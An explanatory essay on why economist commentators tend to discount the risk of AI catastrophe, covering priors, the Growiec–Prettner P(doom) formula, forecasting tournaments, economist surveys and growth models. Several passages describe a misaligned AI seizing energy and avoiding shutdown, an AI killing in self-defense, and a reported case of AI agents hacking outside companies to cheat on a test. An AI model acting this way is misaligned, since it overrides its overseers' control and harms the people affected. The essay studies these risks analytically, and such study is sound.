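# Economists' assumptions and the risk of AI catastrophe

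## What do economist commentators assume about AI?

Many economists who write for a general readership expect artificial intelligence to change work, prices and whole industries, but give little weight to the possibility that it ends in disaster for humanity. People who work on AI safety tend to expect similar changes but take the risk of disaster more seriously. The disagreement reached a wide public in September 2026. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) recounts in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that it and its rival OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a coordinated slowdown of AI progress. A slowdown would postpone large benefits, so whether it is worthwhile depends a good deal on how likely the disaster is.

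An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which AI causes human extinction, mass death or a lasting loss of human control over the future. A recession or a wave of layoffs does not qualify. P(doom), short for "probability of doom", usually refers to the chance of extinction this century, though people use it loosely.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work that capable people can do. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some economists use a stricter definition. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025) reserve "transformative" for machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Someone who calls transformative AI unlikely may therefore be using either definition.

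### Three routes to catastrophe

The best-known route to catastrophe is takeover by a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Growiec and Prettner stress that such a system need not be hostile or conscious to be dangerous. Almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach with more energy and computing power, and with nobody able to switch the system off. People also need energy, which is finite, so they lose out once such a system decides who gets it. To take over, the system would have to manage without human help. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (February 2026), Smith says this would require control of mining and refining, chip factories and data centers, and the plants that make robots. He thinks robotics is too crude for this to happen soon.

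People can misuse an AI that has no aims of its own. Smith worries most about a terrorist who strips the safeguards from a nearly state-of-the-art model, then has it design deadly viruses and hack automated laboratories into producing them. He says he does not know whether this is possible. Growiec and Prettner leave misuse and accidents out of their calculations and say the total risk is higher than the part they study.

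People might also lose influence gradually, without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this could follow from current trends and incentives, without any single leap in capability. A company may want people to keep making its important decisions, but a competitor that hands them to faster and cheaper software will undercut it. Armies face the same competitive pressure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version in which AI displaces people from paid work, they can no longer afford the basics, and they lose their autonomy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Even a gradual loss of influence, then, probably requires a long run of improvement in AI.

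Writers disagree about whether losing control of AI must be bad. Smith has long expected something smarter to succeed humanity, and in his most hopeful scenario, machines run civilization and look after a comfortable, mostly useless population. Growiec and Prettner call their version of this "cornucopia" and treat it as the best outcome in their model, even though it involves a lasting loss of human control. A commentator can therefore sound relaxed about doom while expecting an outcome that other people would call a catastrophe.

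### What a prior does

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the specific evidence for it. Bayes' rule tells that person how far the evidence should move them. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a new finding is three times as likely in a world headed for AI catastrophe as in one that is not. A reader with a 1% prior starts at odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 99, or a probability of about 3%. A reader with a 25% prior starts at odds of 1 to 3, and multiplying by three gives 3 to 3, or 50%.

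These two readers agree about how strong the finding is, and neither has made a mistake. Yet the skeptical reader can carry on as before, while the other now sees roughly even odds. After four independent findings of that strength, the skeptical reader would be at 45% and the other at 96%. This is why arguments about AI risk so often fail to change anyone's mind. The parties think they disagree about the evidence, but most of their disagreement comes from the probabilities they started with.

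The starting estimate of the risk usually comes from a comparison. Someone who thinks of AI as the latest in a line of technologies, after the printing press and electricity, will start low because humanity came through all of them. Smith compares a robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native American civilization, and anyone who starts from that comparison will start much higher. Many of economists' standard claims, such as "markets adjust" and "technology spreads slowly", also affect the starting estimate. They summarize how earlier technologies behaved, and they lower the estimate to the extent that AI resembles those technologies.

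### The writers

Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, both of George Mason University, write the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen is the most prominent economist to expect enormous change from AI while discounting doom. Tabarrok's view is less clear. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he posted without comment the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's statement that the Singularity, the point at which machines take over the advance of technology, has already begun. Their colleague Robin Hanson has written about machine intelligence and very long-run growth for decades. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and could use the resources for other things in the meantime.

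Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, has changed his mind about the danger of language models. In 2023 he argued that they would not destroy the human race because they could only talk to people. By 2026 he thought he had overlooked the simple fact that computer code is also a language, and that a model that writes and runs code can do far more than talk.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto who studies innovation, argues that people would have little reason to threaten a superintelligent AI, because they value AI so much that they refuse even to slow its development. That would remove the AI's motive in the usual story, which, as he tells it, has the AI killing people to keep them from shutting it down. He worries more about malicious people who get hold of strong AI before superintelligence arrives. His argument covers only an AI that kills in self-defense,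 and doesn't apply to one that kills people to secure energy for itself.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford (2026) questions whether swapping probability estimates is a good way to begin a conversation about regulating AI, but he accepts that the conversation should include how to prevent AI from killing everyone. Ben Moll, a macroeconomist at the London School of Economics, studies how income and wealth are distributed. Alex Imas, a behavioral economist, and Luis Garicano have questioned whether AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate.

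A smaller group studies the risk itself. Charles Jones of Stanford, a leading theorist of economic growth, weighs faster growth against the chance of extinction. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia studies what happens to wages and distribution when machines can do most work, and *Gradual Disempowerment* builds on an earlier paper he wrote with Joseph Stiglitz. Growiec, of the Warsaw School of Economics, models growth after full automation and asks how much risk a society should accept to get there. All three use the same kinds of growth models and cost-benefit reasoning as the skeptics.

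### From capability to catastrophe

The argument from "AI is improving" to "governments should act to prevent catastrophe" has several steps. More capable AI has some effect on the economy, and that effect changes the value of human labor. That value helps determine who holds power, since rulers and firms that do not need people's work have less reason to heed them. The distribution of power affects the chance of a catastrophe, which in turn affects what governments should do. Economists' common assumptions concern different steps in this argument.

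| Step | Assumption | Consequence if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability → economic effect | Bottlenecks (tasks that limit total output however productive the others become) and slow diffusion (spread into ordinary use) hold AI back | Change comes gradually and leaves time to respond |
| Economic effect → value of human labor | Markets adjust, and people keep a comparative advantage: there is always something they give up least to produce, even if AI is better at everything | People go on earning a living |
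| Value of labor → who holds power | AI is a tool with an owner, and competition prevents a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others | No system or company can override the rest |
| Power → catastrophe | A claim without a track record or a formal model deserves a low prior, and calm financial markets support it | Catastrophe stays a remote possibility |
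| Catastrophe → policy | Governments regulate badly, a theme of public choice, the branch of economics that treats voters, politicians and regulators as self-interested | Even a real risk may not justify intervention |

Unlike the other rows, the policy row has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone could put the risk at 10% and still oppose regulation because they think regulators would make matters worse.

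Growiec and Prettner turn the takeover route into arithmetic. They let p₁ be the probability that transformative AI, in their demanding sense, arrives within some period; p₂ the probability that it then takes over the main decisions; p₃ the probability that its goals are misaligned at that point; and p₄ the probability that an AI with good goals at the outset cannot correct them when they later prove mistaken. Then:

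P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four probabilities to one half gives a risk of about 19%. Lowering p₁ to 0.2 and the others to 0.1 gives 0.38%, roughly a fiftieth as much. Growiec and Prettner chose these values as illustrations, and they know of no survey that has asked experts to estimate the components separately. Still, the exercise shows that someone can arrive at a tiny risk by being moderately doubtful at every step, without being certain of anything.

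In the formula, halving p₁ halves the risk of takeover in that period, so an economist who thinks that capable AI is a long way off has a reason to worry less about takeover for now. But p₁ concerns what AI can do, while economists usually look at its effect on output. Capabilities can be years ahead of that effect, since a laboratory may have a very capable system while most firms have barely reorganized around the last one. The formula also leaves out misuse. Smith's virus plot requires one capable model, some automated laboratories and one person who wants to use them, and it could happen in a year when growth is 2%.

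"AI will raise growth only slowly" and "AI is unlikely to kill us" are different claims, and evidence for the first is at best partial evidence for the second. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarizes Garicano and Imas as finding that AI progress has sped up, but that each further unit of progress costs more in research spending, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, is less likely, and so is a sudden takeover that depends on one. Their findings have much less bearing on the risks from viruses or from companies handing over their decisions to AI one at a time.

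Yglesias (2026) points out in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that the people most worried about AI believe both that its capabilities will accelerate in a transformative way and that this carries a real chance of extinction. The most enthusiastic optimists share the first belief. Knowing that someone expects AI to transform the economy therefore reveals little about whether they see a real chance of extinction.

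### Radical change without doom: Cowen in 2023

Cowen (2023) shows how an economist can hold the first belief and discount the second. His essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* appeared on Marginal Revolution in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. AI has advanced since then, but hardly any of his argument depends on what models could do at the time.

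Cowen argues that most living Americans have lived in a bubble "outside of history", because they have known only American dominance abroad and no radical technological change at home. In his view, AI ends the technological stability, and American dominance may be ending too. Nobody at the start of printing foresaw its effects, which included the scientific revolution and, in his telling, the Wars of Religion, and nobody foresaw the effects of fossil fuels. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also warns that people become gloomier the longer they reason about the future from a blank slate, because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that hold a society together.

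The warning about method is the strongest part, and Bayes' rule shows why. If clever people would produce persuasive arguments for doom whether or not doom was coming, then hearing one has a likelihood ratio close to one and should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. This is a reason to discount arguments, but it has less force against observations. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked outside companies in an attempt to cheat on a test. Amodei gave the attack, which nobody had to deduce from a blank slate, as one of his reasons for wanting a slowdown.

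Cowen's agnosticism is weaker than it looks. Extinction, mass death and permanent loss of control can each come about in many ways, and many unlikely scenarios may add up to a likely outcome. The total depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we split the future into a hundred equally likely stories, one of which ends in catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 1%. Growiec and Prettner also use the phrase "radical agnosticism", for the case in which all four of their probabilities are one half, and the result there is 19%. We cannot tell from ignorance alone which division is right. Cowen does not keep strictly to his agnosticism either, since he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is the kind of forecast he says nobody can make.

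He does have an answer to the obvious objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He thinks staying on the ground isn't an option, because the old stability is ending anyway and the choice is between upheaval with the benefits of AI and upheaval without them. He also thinks China may develop advanced AI first if America waits, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He concludes, "We should take the plunge", though he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

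A little earlier, Cowen had dismissed the risk for a different reason. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* reproduces part of an interview from before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In it he said he had never been convinced that AI would rise up and destroy the world, because it was a predictive language model that did not think and could not act on the physical world in the way required. That claim about capability is close to the one Smith made in 2023 and later withdrew, and the spread of AI agents has badly weakened it. The essay's case for going ahead does not depend on this claim. It rests mainly on the lack of a safe alternative, which is a political judgment. A reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could therefore still accept the case, while one who puts it at 1% could reject it because an agreement with China seems within reach.

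## Do economists rate the risk lower than others do?

Economists probably do rate the risk lower, but there is little direct evidence. Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of economists on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The best figures on economists' views are about growth and jobs, so any answer has to combine them with the best estimates of extinction risk, which come from other forecasters.

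### Forecasts of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and described it in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. The rest were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on questions about the near future, mostly geopolitical ones. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and argument, and the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

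The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%. The groups also disagreed widely about the chance that world output would ever grow by 15% in a single year, several times the usual rate. The superforecasters' estimate fell from about 5% to about 2.5%, while the experts' was about 25%. If anything, months of exposure to the other side's arguments seem to have made the superforecasters more doubtful.

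Superforecasters are not economists, so these numbers don't measure what economists think. They do show that people can reach a very low estimate without any training in economics. The numbers are also old, since the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to see whether engaging with each other for longer would bring the two sides closer. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that each participant spent between 20 and 80 hours on the exercise. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the skeptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither side moved much toward the other.

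To move from 0.12% (odds of about 1 to 830) to 20% (odds of 1 to 4), a skeptic would need evidence some 200 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

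The two sides nearly agreed when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, which included a large fall in population or well-being. The skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Someone who gives 0.12% for this century may therefore still think AI is dangerous and expect the danger to arrive slowly.

Neither side has a better track record so far. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 2022 superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered several subjects besides AI, and none of them could test a forecast about 2100. The results for 2030 won't settle much either, because most of the existential risk forecasts for that year were very low, as the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes.

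### How much growth economists expect

The most plentiful evidence of economists' own views is their growth forecasts. The economist Tom Cunningham has charted predictions of AI's economic impact, dividing the forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reproduces the chart. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a range of 0.1% to 30% for published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade.

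Economists also differ so widely among themselves that knowing a forecaster is an economist tells you little about the forecast. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor or capital cannot explain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points, at least seven times as much. Korinek has modeled an economy after AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse.

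Cunningham thought that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, economists predict modest growth because they expect modestly capable AI, and they would predict growth similar to the insiders' forecasts if they expected the same AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave a probability for each of three scenarios for AI in 2030, then forecast the American economy under each. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does the work as cheaply and reliably as they do.

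| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Yearly growth, 2045–49, if progress is rapid | Adults in the labor force in 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The probabilities in the table are averages and the other figures are medians. Economists and AI experts held almost the same view of how fast AI would improve, but they differed over how rapid progress would affect economic growth. At 3.5% a year an economy doubles in 20 years, and at 5.3% it doubles in about 13. The AI experts' median is still far below the 30% growth that some writers consider possible, and the two groups expected about the same share of adults to be working or looking for work.

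The economists were also very uncertain about their forecasts. Their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s, assuming rapid progress, was 1% to 7%. Their pooled forecasts gave a roughly one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labor force by 2050, compared with about 62% now.

Karger and colleagues split the variance of the economists' forecasts by source. For growth up to 2030, about 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would occur. They conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that economists disagree much more about the effects of capable AI than about whether it will arrive.

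Part of this result follows from arithmetic. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the median economist thought rapid progress would raise growth up to 2030 by only about one percentage point over the slower scenarios, so raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% changes an overall growth forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. It would change the forecast much more for somebody who expected rapid progress to bring 20% growth. The small figure therefore reflects the economists' shared belief that AI of this kind changes growth only modestly. It also describes disagreement among economists, while Cunningham was mainly explaining why economists differ from AI insiders.

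The survey also has limits. The questions took about eight hours to answer, and most of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted did not take part. Those who did were younger and more European than the profession as a whole, though reweighting for this changed the results little. Only two came from the list of especially well-known economists, who are the ones the public hears from. Respondents might also have imagined different AI systems when they read "rapid", in which case some of the apparent disagreement about economics is actually disagreement about AI.

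### Which dangers economists name

The survey did not ask for a probability of extinction, and the subject came up only in the written explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, lists existential risk alongside war and social collapse among the extreme outcomes that some economists thought could affect GDP. Treating extinction as an influence on GDP is odd, but natural in response to a question about GDP. Some respondents with the highest growth forecasts wrote that GDP might stop being a useful measure, or that the United States might no longer exist.

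Other surveys of economists cover nearer-term dangers. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey saw little risk of a recession soon. Their most common answer for when the next one would begin was 2029 or later, and they thought its most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. A macroeconomist could therefore easily take "AI risk" to mean the risk that the AI boom ends.

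In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter organized by Stanford's digital economy lab. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes most of its four sentences. The signatories say that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They name only one risk, large-scale job displacement, and do not mention extinction, misuse or loss of control.

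The omission doesn't show that the signatories think those risks are small. They wrote that the risks *include* job displacement, and a short letter with hundreds of signatures has to be limited to what all the signatories accept. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist, also signed it, and he has warned repeatedly that AI could cause human extinction. The letter is better evidence that many leading economists now say in public that AI could bring an unprecedented upheaval. This is compatible with the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% under rapid progress, because the letter describes what could happen and a median is the middle of a range of forecasts.

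*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a November survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The economists' letter calls for institutions that steer AI but does not ask for a slowdown. The difference in attitude seems real, but it is a poor measure of how the groups rate the risk, because support for a slowdown also depends on how harmful a person thinks delay would be, and economists may give more weight to lost growth.

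Economists who forecast low growth from AI are not always complacent about its risks. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) reproduces a series of questions by Acemoglu, whose productivity estimate is among the lowest. In it, Acemoglu says it is obvious that current models do things at odds with human objectives. He attributes this to "distorted intelligence", a byproduct of how AI companies train their models, and thinks talk of superintelligence obscures the problem. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, another Nobel laureate, worries less about AI than about the social and political institutions around it, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2026).

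### How the forecasts have turned out

If economists have been consistently wrong about AI, their doubts about catastrophe deserve less weight. The most relevant evidence is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AGI. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

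Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In December 2024 the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

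Todd does not score economists as a separate group. Some of his comparisons come from a forecasting panel whose experts include economists, computer scientists and people from AI companies, so its averages don't show how accurate the economists were. The mathematics forecast came from AI researchers, which makes it hard to blame underestimates of AI on economics.

Forecasters did better in other evaluations. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. People who expected rapid progress have also made errors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

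Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says it hasn't had one. This is only weak evidence for the skeptics' view, because Todd also predicted no large effect, even though he argued that AGI could well arrive by 2030.

### Does training in economics cause the discount?

Some critics, economists among them, think that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. For two centuries economists have been right to tell a worried public that machines create better jobs instead of making workers useless. The critics say the profession came to treat this as a law, though it was only true of machines that could do part of what a person does. Their evidence comes mostly from conversations with colleagues and from reading what economists write. It may be accurate, but it isn't enough to tell whether training or something else explains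 how economists think about AGI.

One rival explanation is that economists underrate the technology. Krugman wrote in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* that economists in general don't know enough about it to make an informed judgment. But the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected about as much progress as the AI experts did, which counts against this being the main cause, at least among economists willing to spend a day on the question. A later panel, in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability but still made much the same economic forecasts.

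Selection surely affects both AI safety experts and the economists who study catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has an obvious reason to go into AI safety, so the experts are a worried group before they learn anything further. Some of the gap between them and economists would therefore exist even if studying economics didn't change anyone's views. The economists who study catastrophe may likewise have picked the subject because it already worried them, so their concern doesn't show what a typical economist would conclude after looking into it.

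General caution probably explains a good deal too. Superforecasters' growth forecasts are close to those of economists, and in 2022 they rated extinction far less likely than AI experts did. Computer scientists' forecasts about mathematics were off by decades. Karger and colleagues suggest that their respondents may have stuck too closely to past data, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions. People who start from the historical record tend to forecast more of the same, whatever their field.

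Given the same description of rapid progress, economists expected less growth in the 2040s than any other group, and these explanations don't obviously account for that. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes this kind of gap largely to economists' belief in bottlenecks, also known as weak links. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built a growth model around that idea. Economists learn about bottlenecks in their training, so the critics may be right on this point.

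Asterisk's essay, by a writer skeptical of a radical break in history, suggests that the two camps differ in their starting beliefs and perhaps not in their beliefs about AI. This fits the 2023 experiment, in which dozens of hours of argument changed almost nothing. It is also compatible with the complaint about training, because economists could plausibly acquire their starting beliefs in graduate school. Researchers could test this by questioning the same students before and after an economics degree, alongside similar students of other subjects. They would need to ask about catastrophe directly and hold the assumed capabilities of AI fixed.

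Even clear evidence that economists rate the risk lower would not show that they are wrong. Training in physics makes people doubt perpetual motion machines, and they are right to. The critics also have to show that what economists learn stops being true once machines can do nearly everything people do.

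## Why do economists expect markets to adjust smoothly?

Economists learn early how a market settles after a disturbance. Suppose that at $6 a pair, sellers offer 1,200 pairs of socks a week but buyers want only 900. Sellers with unsold stock cut the price, which attracts buyers and leads some producers to make fewer socks. At $5, buyers want 1,000 pairs and sellers offer 1,000, so nobody has a reason to change anything. An equilibrium is a price like this one, at which the amount people want to buy equals the amount others want to sell.

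Nobody has to plan the adjustment. Each sock maker decides whether one more pair would sell for more than it costs to make, and each buyer decides whether one more pair is worth the price. Economists call these small decisions marginal. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, the price would jump, and the large profits would draw in new factories that would bring the price back near its old level within months.

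Albrecht (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a scenario by Citrini Research. In that scenario, AI replaces office workers, who then spend less, so companies cut costs by buying more AI, until unemployment reaches 10% in 2028. Citrini says this spiral has no natural brake, and Albrecht replies that prices are the brake. When AI makes a service cheap, customers have money left over for other things, and whoever owns the AI spends or invests the income from it. Albrecht admits that panics happen and that growth can feed on itself, but he treats stabilizing feedback as the default and expects anyone who predicts a runaway process to give a specific reason.

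That demand is sensible, but price adjustment corrects only shortages and gluts. It doesn't stop an AI system from pursuing the wrong aims, and a labor market can be in equilibrium at a wage nobody could live on.

### Two reassuring records

American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, doubling about every 35 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time without changing the long-run rate much. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) likewise describes growth in income per person in the leading economies as constant for 150 years. An economist who starts from this record may expect AI to keep growth at 2% for another generation rather than raise it.

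The other record concerns jobs. People who fear automation often assume that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for everyone else. Economists call this the "lump of labor" fallacy. Automation lowers costs and prices, buyers spend what they save on other things, and producing those things takes work. Borretti (2026), in *The Education of a Doomer*, reckons that we have automated 99% of the jobs people did in 1790, without mass unemployment. Albrecht's example is the cash machine. It made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose as their work shifted to sales and customer service. (It has fallen since, as customers moved to banking by phone.)

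None of this shows that people will always do the new work. Borretti used to rely on the record but no longer does, because a truly general AI that is smarter, faster and cheaper than people might take the new jobs too.

### A market with no resting point

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) offers the kind of specific reason that Albrecht asks for. He accepts that ordinary markets settle down (the sock example is his), but argues that a market for AGI would not, because two well-supported principles of economics have opposite implications there.

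One principle, the lesson about the lump of labor, is that labor keeps its value in the long run when a population grows. Wages may dip for a while, but the newcomers find new productive things to do. The other principle is that a manufactured product ends up cheaper when demand for it grows. Its price may rise for a while, but then producers build factories and get better at making it. Economists call this pattern an experience curve.

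Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a package of chips, software, electricity and robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and doing research. The package does the work of labor, but factories produce it. If it behaves like labor, the price of hiring it stays high however much of it there is, but if it behaves like a product, the price keeps falling. In the second case, Byrnes guesses that the price would end up well under ten cents an hour.

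The price of AGI can't both stay high and fall. While the price is high, manufacturers profit by building more AGI. As it falls, putting AGI to work on new projects becomes profitable, which raises demand again. In the sock market this process ends, because people only want so many socks. In the AGI market, supply and demand would keep driving each other up, and Byrnes concludes that the world economy would grow by far more than 100% a year. Economists reject such growth rates, again on the basis of history. Byrnes calls this a trilemma because, with AGI, three things cannot all be true: labor keeps its value, manufactured goods get cheaper, and growth stays modest.

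Economists can reply that equilibrium is compatible with growth. At any moment there is some price at which buyers take all the AGI on offer, even if both supply and demand are larger a month later. Economists routinely model growing economies this way. This reply is correct, but it only addresses Byrnes's wording. It doesn't refute his claim that the market never comes to rest, and the remaining dispute is about how fast the market would change.

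Scarcity is a more substantial objection. An experience curve describes one product in a much larger economy, which can easily supply its inputs. If AGI became most of the economy, doubling it would mean doubling the supply of chips and electricity, and the plants and mines behind them, so costs could rise instead of falling. Producers can design around a scarce part, and the human brain shows that intelligence can run on common materials and very little power. But redesigning an industry takes time, and some steps have to wait for others. AGI would also sell into many markets at once, so software work might be almost free while robots that can fix a boiler were still expensive.

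Byrnes accepts that the process would end eventually, but only once solar cells and factories cover the Earth's surface. Scarcity therefore limits how fast the economy could grow and how large it could get, but it gives no reason to expect growth near 2%. Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI obeys the law and does not take over, although he expects a takeover. His trilemma is therefore about growth and has little direct bearing on catastrophe.

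### Which history is the right guide?

Steady growth is quite new. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) quotes the economist Steven Landsburg, who says that for almost all of human history nearly everyone lived on the equivalent of $400 to $600 a year. The growth rate looks constant over the last 150 years but rising over the last 10,000, so someone who considers the longer period will find Byrnes's conclusion much less strange.

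Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the speeding up with a short model. Output depends on technology A and population p, with the amount of land fixed, so income per person is

y = A × p^(α − 1)

where α is between zero and one. More people on the same land means less for each. Kremer then assumes, following Malthus, that population grows until income falls to a subsistence level, so better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Together these assumptions give

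growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

If the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. The data roughly fit this pattern. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, by about 0.04% from then until the year 1, by 0.07% from then until 1600, and by 2% in the 1960s. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other before 1500, and found that those with more land, and so more people at the start, had advanced faster. This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than the rise in growth rates, which has many possible explanations.

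In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) interprets the same history as a series of jumps between steady growth rates. In his preferred model, world output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it is heading for a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. If another jump of similar size followed, the economy would double about every two weeks. That forecast extrapolates from only two or three earlier jumps, and the model's record is mixed. Fitted to data up to 1900, it implied a 22-fold increase in output over the twentieth century, but the actual increase was 37-fold. Since 2000, the growth it predicts has looked too fast, because output took until 2019 to double.

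Roodman (2020) fitted a stochastic model to world output since 10,000 BCE in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. In the median run, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could surge or collapse. The model also fits less well than it first appears to, because growth was faster in the nineteenth century than the earlier data implied, and has been slower than implied since 1990.

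In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, technology improves at a fixed rate that the model does not explain, so the economy settles into steady growth. In effect, Solow assumed the steadiness. Roodman shows what happens if society can also invest in technology. Suppose the economy has one unit of technology and one unit of every other input, such as workers and factories, and produces one unit of output. If investment raises both to two units, twice the inputs are used twice as well, and output rises to four units. With four times as much to invest, the next round adds four units to each instead of one, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

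The ancient figures are little better than educated guesses. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Kremer and Hanson rely on the same atlas of historical population for most of the last 12,000 years, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figures. Still, nobody doubts that growth was far slower in the Stone Age than it is now.

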